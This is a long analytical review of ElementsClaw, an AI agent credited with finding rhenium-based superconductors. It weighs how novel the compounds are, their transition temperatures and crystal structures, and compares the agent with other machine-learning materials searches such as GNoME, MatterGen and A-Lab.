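HfZrRe4, Zr3ScRe8 and Zr4VRe7 have the same two-to-one ratio of rhenium to other metals as ZrRe2 and its close relative HfRe2, if the vanadium in Zr4VRe7 is counted with the rhenium. All three are therefore variations on ZrRe2 and HfRe2, which the agent had found were already on record as superconductors.

### How much better than ZrRe2?

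The most detailed measurements of ZrRe2 come from a group around Shifeng Jin, who later supervised the experiments for ElementsClaw. *Weakly Coupled Type-II Superconductivity in a Laves compound ZrRe2* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample made by arc melting, the method the ElementsClaw team also used for its compounds. The sample's heat capacity jumped at 6.27 K and indicated that about 97% of it was superconducting. *Time-reversal symmetry breaking in Re-based superconductors* (Shang and Shiroka, 2021), a review of rhenium alloys, gives a critical temperature of about 6 K for HfRe2.

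| Compound | Written as a variation on ZrRe2 | Resistance starts to fall (K) | Magnetic onset (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZrRe2 | – | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Zr3ScRe8 | A quarter of the zirconium replaced by scandium | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| HfZrRe4 | Half of the zirconium replaced by hafnium | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Zr4VRe7 | An eighth of the rhenium replaced by vanadium | – | 3.5 |

Zr3ScRe8 has a transition temperature about 0.35 K higher than ZrRe2's, whether measured by resistance or magnetism. That may be a real improvement, but it is smaller than the spread in published values for ZrRe2, which range from 6 to 7 K according to Shang and Shiroka. HfZrRe4's transition temperature is slightly higher than ZrRe2's by resistance and slightly lower by magnetism, while Zr4VRe7's is clearly lower.

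A measured transition temperature for ScRe2 would show whether the scandium mixture superconducts at a higher temperature than both its parent compounds. Shang and Shiroka's survey doesn't cover ScRe2 because it starts with titanium, one column to the right of scandium in the periodic table.

Elements-T predicted a critical temperature of more than 9 K for Zr3ScRe8. Assuming that the new compound would have the same critical temperature as ZrRe2 would have been more accurate, with an error of about 0.3 K. ZrRe2 has 12 atoms per cell, too many for the JARVIS collection, so the network was probably not trained on a critical temperature for the compound that would have helped it most.

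### Laves phases and the rhenium layer

ZrRe2 is a Laves phase, a type of metallic compound with the general formula AB2, in which large A atoms and smaller B atoms pack tightly together. Yu and colleagues cite more than 300 Laves phases with two elements and more than 900 with three. The atoms pack best when the A atoms are about 1.2 times as wide as the B atoms. Zirconium, hafnium and scandium atoms all have a radius of about 1.6 Å, while rhenium and vanadium are closer to 1.35 Å. Judging by size alone, hafnium and scandium should replace zirconium, and vanadium should replace rhenium.

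Laves phases come in three common forms, C14, C15 and C36, which differ in how their layers stack. ZrRe2 and HfRe2 are both C14, a hexagonal form. Each unit cell contains four zirconium or hafnium atoms and eight rhenium atoms.

The new compounds' odd formulas come from this cell. Swapping one of its four zirconium atoms for scandium gives Zr3ScRe8, and swapping one of its eight rhenium atoms for vanadium gives Zr4VRe7. The agent searched hafnium, zirconium and rhenium on a grid of 12-atom formulas, which happened to match the cell of the two known superconductors.

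Six of the eight rhenium atoms lie in two flat layers, and the other two sit between the layers, alongside the zirconium. Each layer is a kagome lattice of corner-sharing triangles. In ZrRe2, the triangles alternate in size, with sides of 2.58 and 2.68 Å.

Physicists are interested in kagome lattices because their geometry can trap electrons. In an idealised kagome layer, an electron's possible paths cancel one another out, which leaves many electron states at nearly the same energy. These states can favour superconductivity if their energy is close to the Fermi level. Yu and colleagues found no such states near the Fermi level in their DFT calculations of ZrRe2.

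They did find that most of the states there belong to rhenium, especially the rhenium in the kagome layers, and they attributed the superconductivity mainly to those atoms. The layer therefore seems to matter because it contains rhenium, and there is no sign yet that its triangles contribute anything special. The finding also gave Jin a reason not to replace the rhenium before ElementsClaw existed. Keeping the rhenium was one of the two rules that led the team to Zr3ScRe8, though the team's paper presents it as a lesson from the new experiments.

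The older literature adds to the doubts that magnetic vanadium is why Zr2VRe3 failed. Replacing all the rhenium in ZrRe2 with vanadium gives ZrV2, another Laves phase, which superconducts at 9.6 K according to the book *Room-Temperature Superconductivity*. Shang and Shiroka list a transition temperature of 9.4 K for an alloy of rhenium with 10% vanadium, far above pure rhenium's 2.7 K.

Zr2VRe3 has the same proportions of elements as Mg2Ir3Si, which Yu and colleagues mention as an ordered Laves phase, meaning that each element occupies its own sites. If Zr2VRe3 is ordered in the same way, the vanadium occupies only the sites between the kagome layers, and the layers themselves are pure rhenium. In that case, damage to the kagome layer could not explain why the compound failed.

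### A mismatch in the crystal symmetry

Li and colleagues describe the hexagonal framework of their compounds with the space group P6/mmm, whereas Yu and colleagues assign ZrRe2 to P6₃/mmc.

A crystal with P6/mmm symmetry looks the same after a 60° turn about certain axes, while one with P6₃/mmc symmetry must also be shifted half a cell along the axis. ZrRe2 needs the shift because its two kagome layers are not directly above each other, and the turn and shift together move one onto the other. Replacing some of the atoms can remove symmetries but can't change P6₃/mmc into P6/mmm. Taken literally, the paper's P6/mmm label would mean that the new compounds stack their layers differently from ZrRe2.

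The P6/mmm label is more likely a slip. Crystallographers also use a simpler classification that ignores shifts, in which P6₃/mmc belongs to the class 6/mmm, and someone could easily have put a P in front of that. It would also be strange for a mixture of HfRe2 and ZrRe2 to have a different structure from the one both compounds share and still superconduct at almost the same temperature. The refined cell dimensions and atomic positions would show which label is correct. If P6/mmm is right, the team has found a new structure for this ratio of elements, which would be more interesting than what they claim.

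### The earlier history of Hf21Re25

Hf21Re25 has a different ratio, about 1.2 rhenium atoms per hafnium atom, but part of its structure has the same Laves-type packing as ZrRe2. Cenzual, Parthé and Waterstrat first described the structure type in 1986, in the zirconium version, Zr21Re25. According to their paper's title, the packing forms infinite columns, each 12 Å thick.

Hf21Re25 has been on record since at least 2021, when *The AFLOW Library of Crystallographic Prototypes* (Hicks, Mehl and colleagues), a catalogue of structure types, listed it as one of four compounds that share the structure of Zr21Re25. That structure's smallest repeating unit has 92 atoms, which helps explain why nobody had calculated the critical temperature of Hf21Re25 as a matter of routine.

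In the same year, Shang and Shiroka reviewed rhenium's alloys metal by metal. They wrote that Zr21Re25 "has not been studied" and that the physical properties of Hf21Re25 "remain largely unknown". Five years later, the agent recommended the same two compounds, adding a prediction that they would superconduct.

Hf21Re25 may still have been tested earlier under a different formula. *The Superconductivity of Some Intermetallic Compounds*, by Blaugher, Taylor and Hulm, reported a search of the rhenium–hafnium system for superconductivity down to 1 K in the early 1960s. Nobody had yet described the 21:25 structure, so they would have recorded any sample near that ratio under another formula, and a literature search for "Hf21Re25" would miss it. The results they considered most significant were in alloys, not compounds.

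Li and colleagues dismissed the leftover hafnium in their sample as a source of the signal. But Blaugher and colleagues found superconductivity in hafnium's high-temperature form when it contained rhenium or molybdenum, and suggested that this might explain the false signals that laboratories sometimes saw in supposedly pure hafnium. An alloy with one rhenium atom in eight could not have produced the team's signal, because Shang and Shiroka report that it superconducts only below 1.7 K, and the sample's resistance had already reached zero at 2.0 K. Other proportions might superconduct at higher temperatures, so the leftover hafnium deserves more attention than the team gave it.

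### Four meanings of "new"

A superconductor can be new because nobody had combined its elements in those proportions, because its crystal structure was unknown, because nobody had measured its superconductivity, or because it belongs to a family with no previously known superconductors. The July announcement did not distinguish between these kinds of novelty. The table is based on the assumption that the first three compounds have the same crystal structure as ZrRe2.

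| Compound | New composition | New structure | Newly measured superconductivity | New family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | Apparently new as a real sample, but already in a database | No | Yes | No |
| HfZrRe4 | Apparently | No | Yes | No |
| Zr4VRe7 | Apparently new as a real sample, but GNoME had predicted it | Only compared with GNoME's version | Yes | No |
| Hf21Re25 | No | No | Yes, if the signal is genuine | Possibly |

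The announcement is accurate in the third sense but hard to defend in the fourth, except perhaps for Hf21Re25. That compound could be the first known superconductor with its structure type, but the evidence for it is the weakest of the four.

Composition is a poor measure of novelty in this family because the metals mix freely. Li and colleagues accept this when they count their three solid solutions of hafnium and zirconium as one compound. The same reasoning applies to Zr3ScRe8, in which scandium replaces some of the zirconium in a framework already known to superconduct. By a strict count, the project produced three variations on ZrRe2 (with hafnium, scandium and vanadium) and one separate compound.

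Researchers have also found new superconductors among rhenium alloys without an AI agent. *Superconductivity in new family of Rhenium-based binary alloys* (Kushwaha, Meena and colleagues, 2024) reported five, each combining seven parts rhenium with three parts niobium, tantalum, titanium, zirconium or hafnium.

Li and colleagues reasonably answer that they were trying to choose compounds a laboratory could make, not to set records. They concede that Hf21Re25 "is not a high-performance discovery", but the project did well by their own standard, since the team made all seven compounds that the agent expected to superconduct.

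But staying close to ZrRe2 made the test easier, so success is only weak evidence that the agent could find superconductors unlike those already known. A stable compound from a group of elements with no known superconductors would be much stronger evidence, even if it superconducted only below 2 K.

### What 6.5 K is worth

Zr3ScRe8 has a transition temperature about 3 K lower than that of niobium–titanium, the alloy in most hospital scanners, which manufacturers have been drawing into wire since the 1960s. Niobium–titanium superconducts below about 9.5 K, and magnesium diboride and cuprates such as YBCO superconduct at much higher temperatures. Zr3ScRe8 isn't exceptional among rhenium alloys either, since one with 60% molybdenum reaches 12.4 K, according to Shang and Shiroka.

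China Daily's *REBCO key to research in energy technology, report says* (2026) describes uses of superconductors ranging from medical imaging to nuclear fusion. Many of these uses also need strong magnetic fields. Every superconductor has an upper critical field, above which superconductivity disappears, and this limit falls to zero as the material warms to its critical temperature.

Nobody has reported this field for the new compounds, but ZrRe2 gives an idea. Yu and colleagues fitted their measurements with:

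H(T) = H(0) × (1 − T/T_c)^(1 + α)

The upper critical field at absolute zero, H(0), came out at 12.8 tesla. The measured curve of critical field against temperature bends upwards, so it lies below a straight line from 12.8 tesla at absolute zero to zero at T_c. At 4.2 K, the temperature of liquid helium, T/T_c is about two-thirds, so the critical field is at most a third of 12.8 tesla, or about 4.3 tesla. The limit for niobium–titanium at the same temperature is about 10 tesla. A magnet has to run well below its limit to carry a useful current.

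Cost is another obstacle. Rhenium, one of the rarest metals in the Earth's crust, makes up about 80% of ZrRe2 by weight. There is no obvious reason to build anything from these compounds when niobium–titanium performs better, is cheaper and is easier to shape.

### Why physicists study rhenium superconductors

The main scientific interest is that some rhenium superconductors develop weak magnetic fields of their own as they become superconducting, which physicists don't expect from ordinary electron pairs. Reversing time would reverse every current and therefore flip every magnetic field. A conventional superconductor with no outside field would look the same, but these rhenium superconductors would look different, which physicists call time-reversal symmetry breaking.

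The fields are too weak for most instruments, so researchers fire muons into the sample. These short-lived particles behave like tiny magnets, and each one turns in the local magnetic field. After about two microseconds, on average, it decays and emits a positron, usually in the direction its magnetism was pointing. By recording tens of millions of decays, the researchers can detect internal fields as small as a hundredth of a millitesla.

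They first suspected crystals that lack inversion symmetry, which look different when every atom moves to the opposite side of a central point. *Superconducting Properties of the Non-Centrosymmetric Superconductor Re6Hf* (2016) describes the structure of one such crystal. But pure rhenium, whose crystal has inversion symmetry, also shows the effect. In rhenium–molybdenum alloys, the effect disappears when the rhenium content falls below about 88%. Shang and Shiroka conclude that the amount of rhenium matters, but the cause is still unknown. In other respects, these materials look much like conventional superconductors.

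HfRe2 is only two-thirds rhenium, yet researchers have proposed that it breaks time-reversal symmetry as well. Yu and colleagues suspect ZrRe2 may also be unconventional, because its upper critical field is close to the usual theoretical limit for ordinary electron pairs. That evidence is thin, since they measured the transition only up to 5 tesla and extrapolated to higher fields.

The team's hafnium–zirconium mixtures form a series from HfRe2 to ZrRe2 in which the rhenium content stays the same, so muon measurements along the series could show whether replacing hafnium with zirconium changes the effect.

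## Other AI searches for superconductors and new materials

Researchers were using machine learning to find superconductors several years before ElementsClaw. Pogue, New and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors*, reported what they called the first discovery of a new superconductor guided by machine learning. The team, mostly from Johns Hopkins University, found it among alloys of zirconium, indium and nickel. It superconducts at about 9 K, a higher temperature than for any of DAMO's four compounds.

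### A search that learned from its failures

The Johns Hopkins network took only chemical formulas as input. The team trained it on SuperCon, applied it to two databases of calculated crystals and had experts choose which candidates to make. They then added the laboratory results, including the failures, to the training data and retrained the network. They completed this cycle four times. In the ElementsClaw project, by contrast, laboratory results informed the next search only through the researchers.

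Pogue and colleagues wanted to find unfamiliar superconductors, so they discarded candidates whose compositions were too close to a known one, whereas ElementsClaw's search led to compounds very similar to the known superconductor ZrRe2. This probably explains much of why ElementsClaw had a higher success rate. Six of the seven compounds it predicted would superconduct did so. The Johns Hopkins team tested just under 100 compounds and counted six successes, five of which were known superconductors missing from the training data. They compared this with a success rate of about 3% in an earlier search of more than 1,000 compounds without machine learning. But their count was generous, since many of the five superconduct only under pressure or after a change in composition.

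They also never established which compound produced the 9 K signal. It was strongest in samples with compositions between ZrNi2In and Zr2NiIn5, and weak in nearly pure ZrNi2In. Another group measured ZrNi2In in 1999 and saw no superconductivity, but members of that group reported at a 2004 conference that it superconducts at 9 K, so the "first" discovery may have been a rediscovery. The evidence for Zr3ScRe8 and HfZrRe4 is better in this respect, because almost all of each sample was the intended crystal and almost all of it superconducted.

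### Predicted crystals that did not form

A group at the University of Florida has tested AI predictions of superconductors more than once. In *Developing a Complete AI-Accelerated Workflow for Superconductor Discovery*, Gibson, Hire and colleagues (2025) started with 1.3 million candidates and ended with 741 that had critical temperatures above 5 K in DFT calculations. They also used DFT to check how each crystal would vibrate. A crystal fails this check if any vibration has an imaginary frequency, which means its atoms would lower their energy by moving away from their assigned positions.

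The network picked out about 3,300 of 85,700 metals from existing databases, and only 537 of those passed these checks. ElementsClaw's 68,000 candidates have not gone through either check. If they passed at the same rate, about 11,000 would remain, but this is only a rough estimate because the two projects used different networks and thresholds.

The Florida group made two of its candidates by replacing some of the niobium in a known superconductor, Be2Nb3, with hafnium. Initial DFT calculations gave critical temperatures of 14.9 K for Be2Hf2Nb and 7.5 K for Be2HfNb2. A finer calculation, with the repulsion between electrons set to match Be2Nb3, lowered these to 9.3 K and 5.1 K. The measured values were 3.2 K and 4.2 K. X-ray measurements indicated that the hafnium in Be2Hf2Nb occupied two kinds of site, not the one predicted.

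The group's next paper, *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors* (Prakash, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), generated structures with an adapted version of DiffCSP, the generator on which Elements-G is also based. Elements-G starts from a formula, whereas the Florida version starts from a target critical temperature and proposes both the elements and the structure. It could target 10 K, but when the researchers asked for 110 K, far above anything in its training data, it went back to producing crystals with low critical temperatures.

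The researchers selected 773 of the 200,000 generated structures and made 18. Nine of the 18 superconducted above 4.2 K, but X-rays of 11 samples, including all nine superconductors, showed that none had formed the predicted crystal. Most were disordered alloys or mixtures of known compounds. One sample, Re4TaZr, had a predicted critical temperature of 18.7 K and superconducted at 5.25 K, but it contained ZrRe2, the known superconductor that three of ElementsClaw's compounds are based on.

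ElementsClaw's limit of 0.05 eV per atom above the hull would have excluded 13 of the 18 compounds, but it would not have solved the problem, because even the two that DFT placed below the hull formed disordered alloys. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of their generator's structures looked stable because the databases were missing competing phases.

*Generating is not discovering* (Inácio, 2026) put 1,248 structures from Microsoft's MatterGen through a series of filters and found none that was new, stable and likely to superconduct. However, its method looks for electron pairing caused by magnetic fluctuations, which many physicists suspect occurs in iron-based superconductors and cuprates. It finds no such pairing in niobium, which superconducts because of vibrations of its atoms. The result is therefore weak evidence about conventional superconductors, the kind that ElementsClaw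 looks for.

### Two kagome superconductors

In *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (2025), Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues reported two compounds in which ruthenium atoms form flat kagome layers. Theorists at Aalto University in Finland and elsewhere had used machine learning and DFT to screen the whole family of compounds with this structure. A group at Rice University in Texas made and measured the samples.

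The calculated critical temperatures were 3.37 K for YRu3B2 and 1.88 K for LuRu3B2, while the measured values were 0.81 K and 0.95 K. Errors of this size are easy to make with weak superconductors. For YRu3B2, the team inferred an electron–phonon coupling of 0.44 from its measurements and calculated 0.477 with DFT. In the formula the team used, that difference alone raises the critical temperature from about 0.8 K to 1.35 K.

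The laboratory evidence is more thorough than for any of ElementsClaw's compounds. The predicted crystals formed, with only a trace of leftover ruthenium, and at least 90% of each sample screened out the magnetic field. The team also cooled the samples to 0.06 K and saw their heat capacity jump at the transition. Hf21Re25 has not yet had this heat capacity test.

LuRu3B2 also shows that filters can reject real superconductors. The original screen dropped it because its calculated vibrations included weakly imaginary frequencies, but the compound formed and superconducted. Researchers who make only the compounds that pass their filters can't learn how many superconductors the filters reject. ElementsClaw would probably have rejected both compounds, since their calculated critical temperatures are below its 4 K threshold.

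Two other papers reported superconductivity in YRu3B2 in the same month, *Bulk superconductivity in the kagome metal YRu3B2* (2025) and *YRu3B2* (2025). The first came from a search, not based on machine learning, for relatives of the known superconductor LaRu3Si2 that would not distort at high temperature. But it also cited recent calculations by Deng and colleagues, from the machine-learning team, so the two searches were not entirely independent.

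| Search | Compositions made | Predicted critical temperature (K) | Measured (K) | Did the predicted crystal form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogue and colleagues | Just under 100 | – | About 9, for the new superconductor | No structure predicted |
| Gibson and colleagues | 2 | 9.3 and 5.1 | 3.2 and 4.2 | Apparently with disorder |
| Prakash and colleagues | 18 | 6.6 to 19.6 | 4.8 to 9.7, in nine samples | In none of the 11 examined |
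| Albu Mustaf and colleagues | 2 | 3.4 and 1.9 | 0.8 and 0.95 | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | 8 | 6.9 to 11.1, where stated | 2.5 to 6.5, in six samples | The framework did in all seven expected to be stable |

ElementsClaw did well at choosing compounds that form, and its critical temperatures are in the same range as those from the other searches. All the searches that predicted a temperature produced overestimates, probably partly because picking compounds with high predictions favors those whose temperatures are overestimated.

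### Was it the first agent?

DAMO called ElementsClaw the industry's first AI agent for discovering superconductors. Researchers had already used machine learning to find superconductors, so the claim depends on the word "agent". If an agent is a language model that chooses and runs tools, none of the four earlier searches in the table used one, because people or fixed programs determined each next step.

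Other projects were more similar to ElementsClaw. *InvDesFlow* (2024) combines a pretrained network, a crystal generator and DFT to look for high-temperature superconductors. It automates many of the same steps as ElementsClaw, but in a predesigned sequence. Itani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Superconductor Discovery*, used language models to extract 78,203 records from the literature, covering 19,058 compositions. They then trained other language models on those records to recognise superconductors, predict critical temperatures and propose new formulas. These models made the predictions themselves rather than directing other tools. The literature collection is far larger than ElementsClaw's 543 labelled materials, although ElementsClaw also matched each material to a crystal structure.

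DAMO's claim is therefore plausible in a narrow sense. ElementsClaw may be the first system in which a language model ran the search and a laboratory then confirmed new superconductors, though it is hard to prove that nobody did this earlier. Li and colleagues do not claim to be first in their paper's abstract, introduction or discussion.

Being first with an agent also matters less now that agents are easy to obtain. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) connected Anthropic's commercial coding assistant, Claude Code, to Alexandria, their database of calculated crystals, instead of writing a new agent. Their tools include about 145,000 calculations of electron–phonon coupling, about 15 times the number of structures used to train Elements-T on superconducting properties, and a network that predicts critical temperatures from structure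 alone with an average error of 1.35 K. Elements-T had an average error of 0.99 K on a different test.

The published examples concern solar cells and sulphides, so this agent has not yet found a superconductor. Unlike the ElementsClaw team, Pires and colleagues also tested their agent on the same question with fewer tools. With only a web search, it proposed materials already discussed in the literature. They concluded that access to the data mattered more than the tools. Each test was a single run, so the evidence is weak. A similar comparison for ElementsClaw, with a fixed script replacing the language model, would show how much the agent contributed beyond the networks.

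One of their examples is directly relevant to HfZrRe4. The agent first chose a compound of strontium, tin and sulphur, then found that making it from two simpler sulphides would release only 0.006 eV per atom. At furnace temperatures, the tendency of atoms to mix outweighs that energy, so the agent predicted a disordered alloy and dropped the candidate. ElementsClaw's routines contain no such test. With one, the team might have foreseen that hafnium and zirconium would share sites at random.

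### GNoME, MatterGen and A-Lab

Three well-known projects set the expectations for AI in materials research, and chemists have disputed the results of all three.

Google DeepMind's GNoME, published in 2023, used neural networks to estimate the energies of millions of candidate crystals and predict which would be stable. DFT calculations checked the promising ones, and the results went back into training. According to Inácio, GNoME produced 2.2 million structures, of which DeepMind released 380,000 through the Materials Project. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a small random sample and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a 2026 survey of the field, notes that this criticism applies to the predictions, not to the robotic experiments that DeepMind's partners published alongside them. GNoME's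 developers had already reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, which supports the stability calculations but does not show that the compounds are useful.

The collection has since become raw material for other projects, including ElementsClaw, whose Zr4VRe7 began as a GNoME entry.

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures with requested features, such as certain elements or a given stiffness. Its developers, Zeni and colleagues, made one of its proposals, TaCr2O6, and described the sample as a disordered version of the predicted crystal. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, showed that the compound matches a tantalum–chromium oxide first reported in 1971. The two structures look different but become identical when one is rotated by 90°. The older compound was in the dataset that Microsoft's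 team had used to check for novelty.

Juelsholt also refitted the published X-ray data. The original fit had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is impossible and distorts the estimated composition. With realistic vibrations, he estimated that tantalum made up 43% of the metal in the sample, compared with 33% in the target compound and 50% in the 1971 compound. He conceded that his figure might be wrong because the instrument's settings were not on record. He found no other public MatterGen prediction that was already known, apart from some disordered iron oxides that Microsoft's team had flagged themselves, so the case discredits the showcase example more than MatterGen itself.

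A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is a robotic laboratory that mixes powders, heats them and analyses the products by X-ray diffraction. In 2023 its team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that none were new. They judged that about two-thirds were probably known disordered compounds that the software had misidentified as the predicted ordered ones, and that most of the rest were already in the literature.

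Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team replied in January 2026 with a formal correction, *Author Correction*. They wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, rechecked the other 40 by hand and stood by 36. The remaining four were inconclusive, so the count is now 36 out of 57.

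This settles the question of novelty largely in the critics' favour, but a disagreement about identification remains. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that the corrected count still includes partly disordered versions of a target, whereas Leeman and colleagues consider a disordered compound a different material from the ordered one.

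### How ElementsClaw's compounds fare by the same standards

Di Gianluca and colleagues, also at Florida, ran the most useful test for comparison. They tried to make 34 compounds that databases list as stable or nearly stable by arc melting, and counted an attempt as a success only if the predicted ordered crystal formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

| Outcome | Targets |
|---|---|
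| Formed the lowest-energy structure in at least one database | 6 |
| Formed a different ordered structure | 2 |
| Formed a disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Formed another solid solution | 1 |
| Separated into several phases | 11 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

Only three of the 34 were entirely new compounds in a predicted structure, and all three contained platinum. A fourth, YCoSi3, had a new structure, but a 1974 paper had already listed its composition.

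By comparison, ElementsClaw's record of seven compounds formed out of seven looks remarkable, though success depends heavily on which chemical systems researchers search. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one project that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds within a single well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15 in systems with no known three-element compounds. ElementsClaw's rhenium compounds resemble the first case.

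They would also score lower under the Florida rules. The three mixtures of hafnium and zirconium would count as disordered versions, and Hf21Re25 was already a recorded compound. How the other three would be classified depends on whether scandium or vanadium occupies fixed positions in the crystal. For example, Zr3ScRe8 has one scandium atom for every four zirconium-type sites. The reported X-ray result places scandium on those sites but doesn't establish that it always takes the same one.

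Li and colleagues avoided the main weakness of the original A-Lab analysis, which was leaving the identification of many samples to software. They studied only eight compositions, and they acknowledge that the hafnium–zirconium samples are solid solutions. Their claim also depends less on the exact arrangement of the atoms, because a disordered sample that superconducts throughout is still a superconductor.

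Disorder remains a problem for prediction because all of ElementsClaw's networks treat crystals as ordered. Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest addressing this with a model that takes little compute and estimates the probability of disorder from the formula alone. All six targets that formed the lowest-energy structure had a probability of 0.2 or less, while nine of the ten that formed disordered versions had one above 0.5. A low probability does not guarantee that a target will form the lowest-energy structure, since many of the targets that separated into several phases also had one.

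ElementsClaw's literature search is a more direct way to check whether a compound is new. Di Gianluca and colleagues had relied mainly on database labels to exclude known compounds, and discovered only later that YSnCu, ScCrC2 and YCoSi were already in the literature. The Materials Project had marked YSnCu as theoretical even though an experimental database listed it. A language model that reads papers could catch such cases before anyone tries to make the compounds.

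It can still fail when the same crystal has been described in two ways, as happened to MatterGen's novelty check with the tantalum–chromium oxide and to ElementsClaw with BW. It can also miss old papers that are not available as searchable text, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system may overlook preprints and publications in languages other than English.

### Robotic laboratories

ElementsClaw has no robotic laboratory. Li and colleagues describe A-Lab as complementary to their work because it automates making materials, while ElementsClaw focuses on deciding what to make.

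By late 2026, automated laboratories could plan and carry out parts of this work with human help. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, July 2026) describes AutoLabs, a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government institute. Its language models turn a researcher's goal into instructions for a laboratory robot and check them for mistakes, but an expert still has to supervise. The developers plan to add literature searches and more equipment. AutoLabs is a general tool and does not target superconductors.

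Researchers at Johns Hopkins have targeted superconductors since the 2022 study, and people still do the laboratory work there. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) compares synthesis plans written by a researcher with plans written by language models, and human chemists made the samples.

The US company Periodic Labs has named superconductors that work at higher temperatures as a goal. It aims to have AI models propose experiments and robots carry them out. One of its founders, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, is a co-author of the GNoME and A-Lab papers. Inácio reports that AI materials companies raised funding rounds of $30 million to $450 million between 2024 and 2026.

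Compounds like ElementsClaw's would be hard to make in a laboratory designed like A-Lab, because its furnaces heat powders, whereas the team made its rhenium compounds by repeated arc melting. Testing for superconductivity is easier to speed up. The Florida group lowers each sample into liquid helium on a probe that detects its magnetic response, and each test takes about ten minutes. The probe only shows whether a sample superconducts above 4.2 K, so it would have detected superconductivity in Zr3ScRe8 and HfZrRe4 but missed it in Zr4VRe7 and Hf21Re25. If samples could be made quickly enough, the probe could test a few dozen of the 68,000 candidates in a day.

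### Batteries, catalysts and thermoelectrics

Li and colleagues want to use ElementsClaw for three other kinds of material: solid electrolytes, which carry ions through a battery; solid catalysts, which speed up chemical reactions at their surfaces; and thermoelectrics, which turn a temperature difference into a voltage. The agent would build a tool for each, the way it built Elements-C. The paper reports no results for these materials.

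Thermoelectrics are the closest to what the system already does. Physicists rate them by a figure of merit:

ZT = S²σT / κ

S is the Seebeck coefficient, σ the electrical conductivity, T the temperature and κ the thermal conductivity. Elements-T already predicts S. It predicts σ and the electrons' contribution to κ only relative to the average time between an electron's collisions, which varies between materials. It does not predict the contribution from vibrations of the crystal, which is often the larger part of κ in a good thermoelectric. The agent would need data on collision times and on the heat carried by vibrations to rank candidates properly.

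Pretraining on atomic forces should help with electrolytes, because an ion has to squeeze past neighbouring atoms to move through a solid. Catalysts look harder because Elements was pretrained on crystals and separate molecules, with no dedicated set of molecules attached to catalyst surfaces, where the reactions take place.
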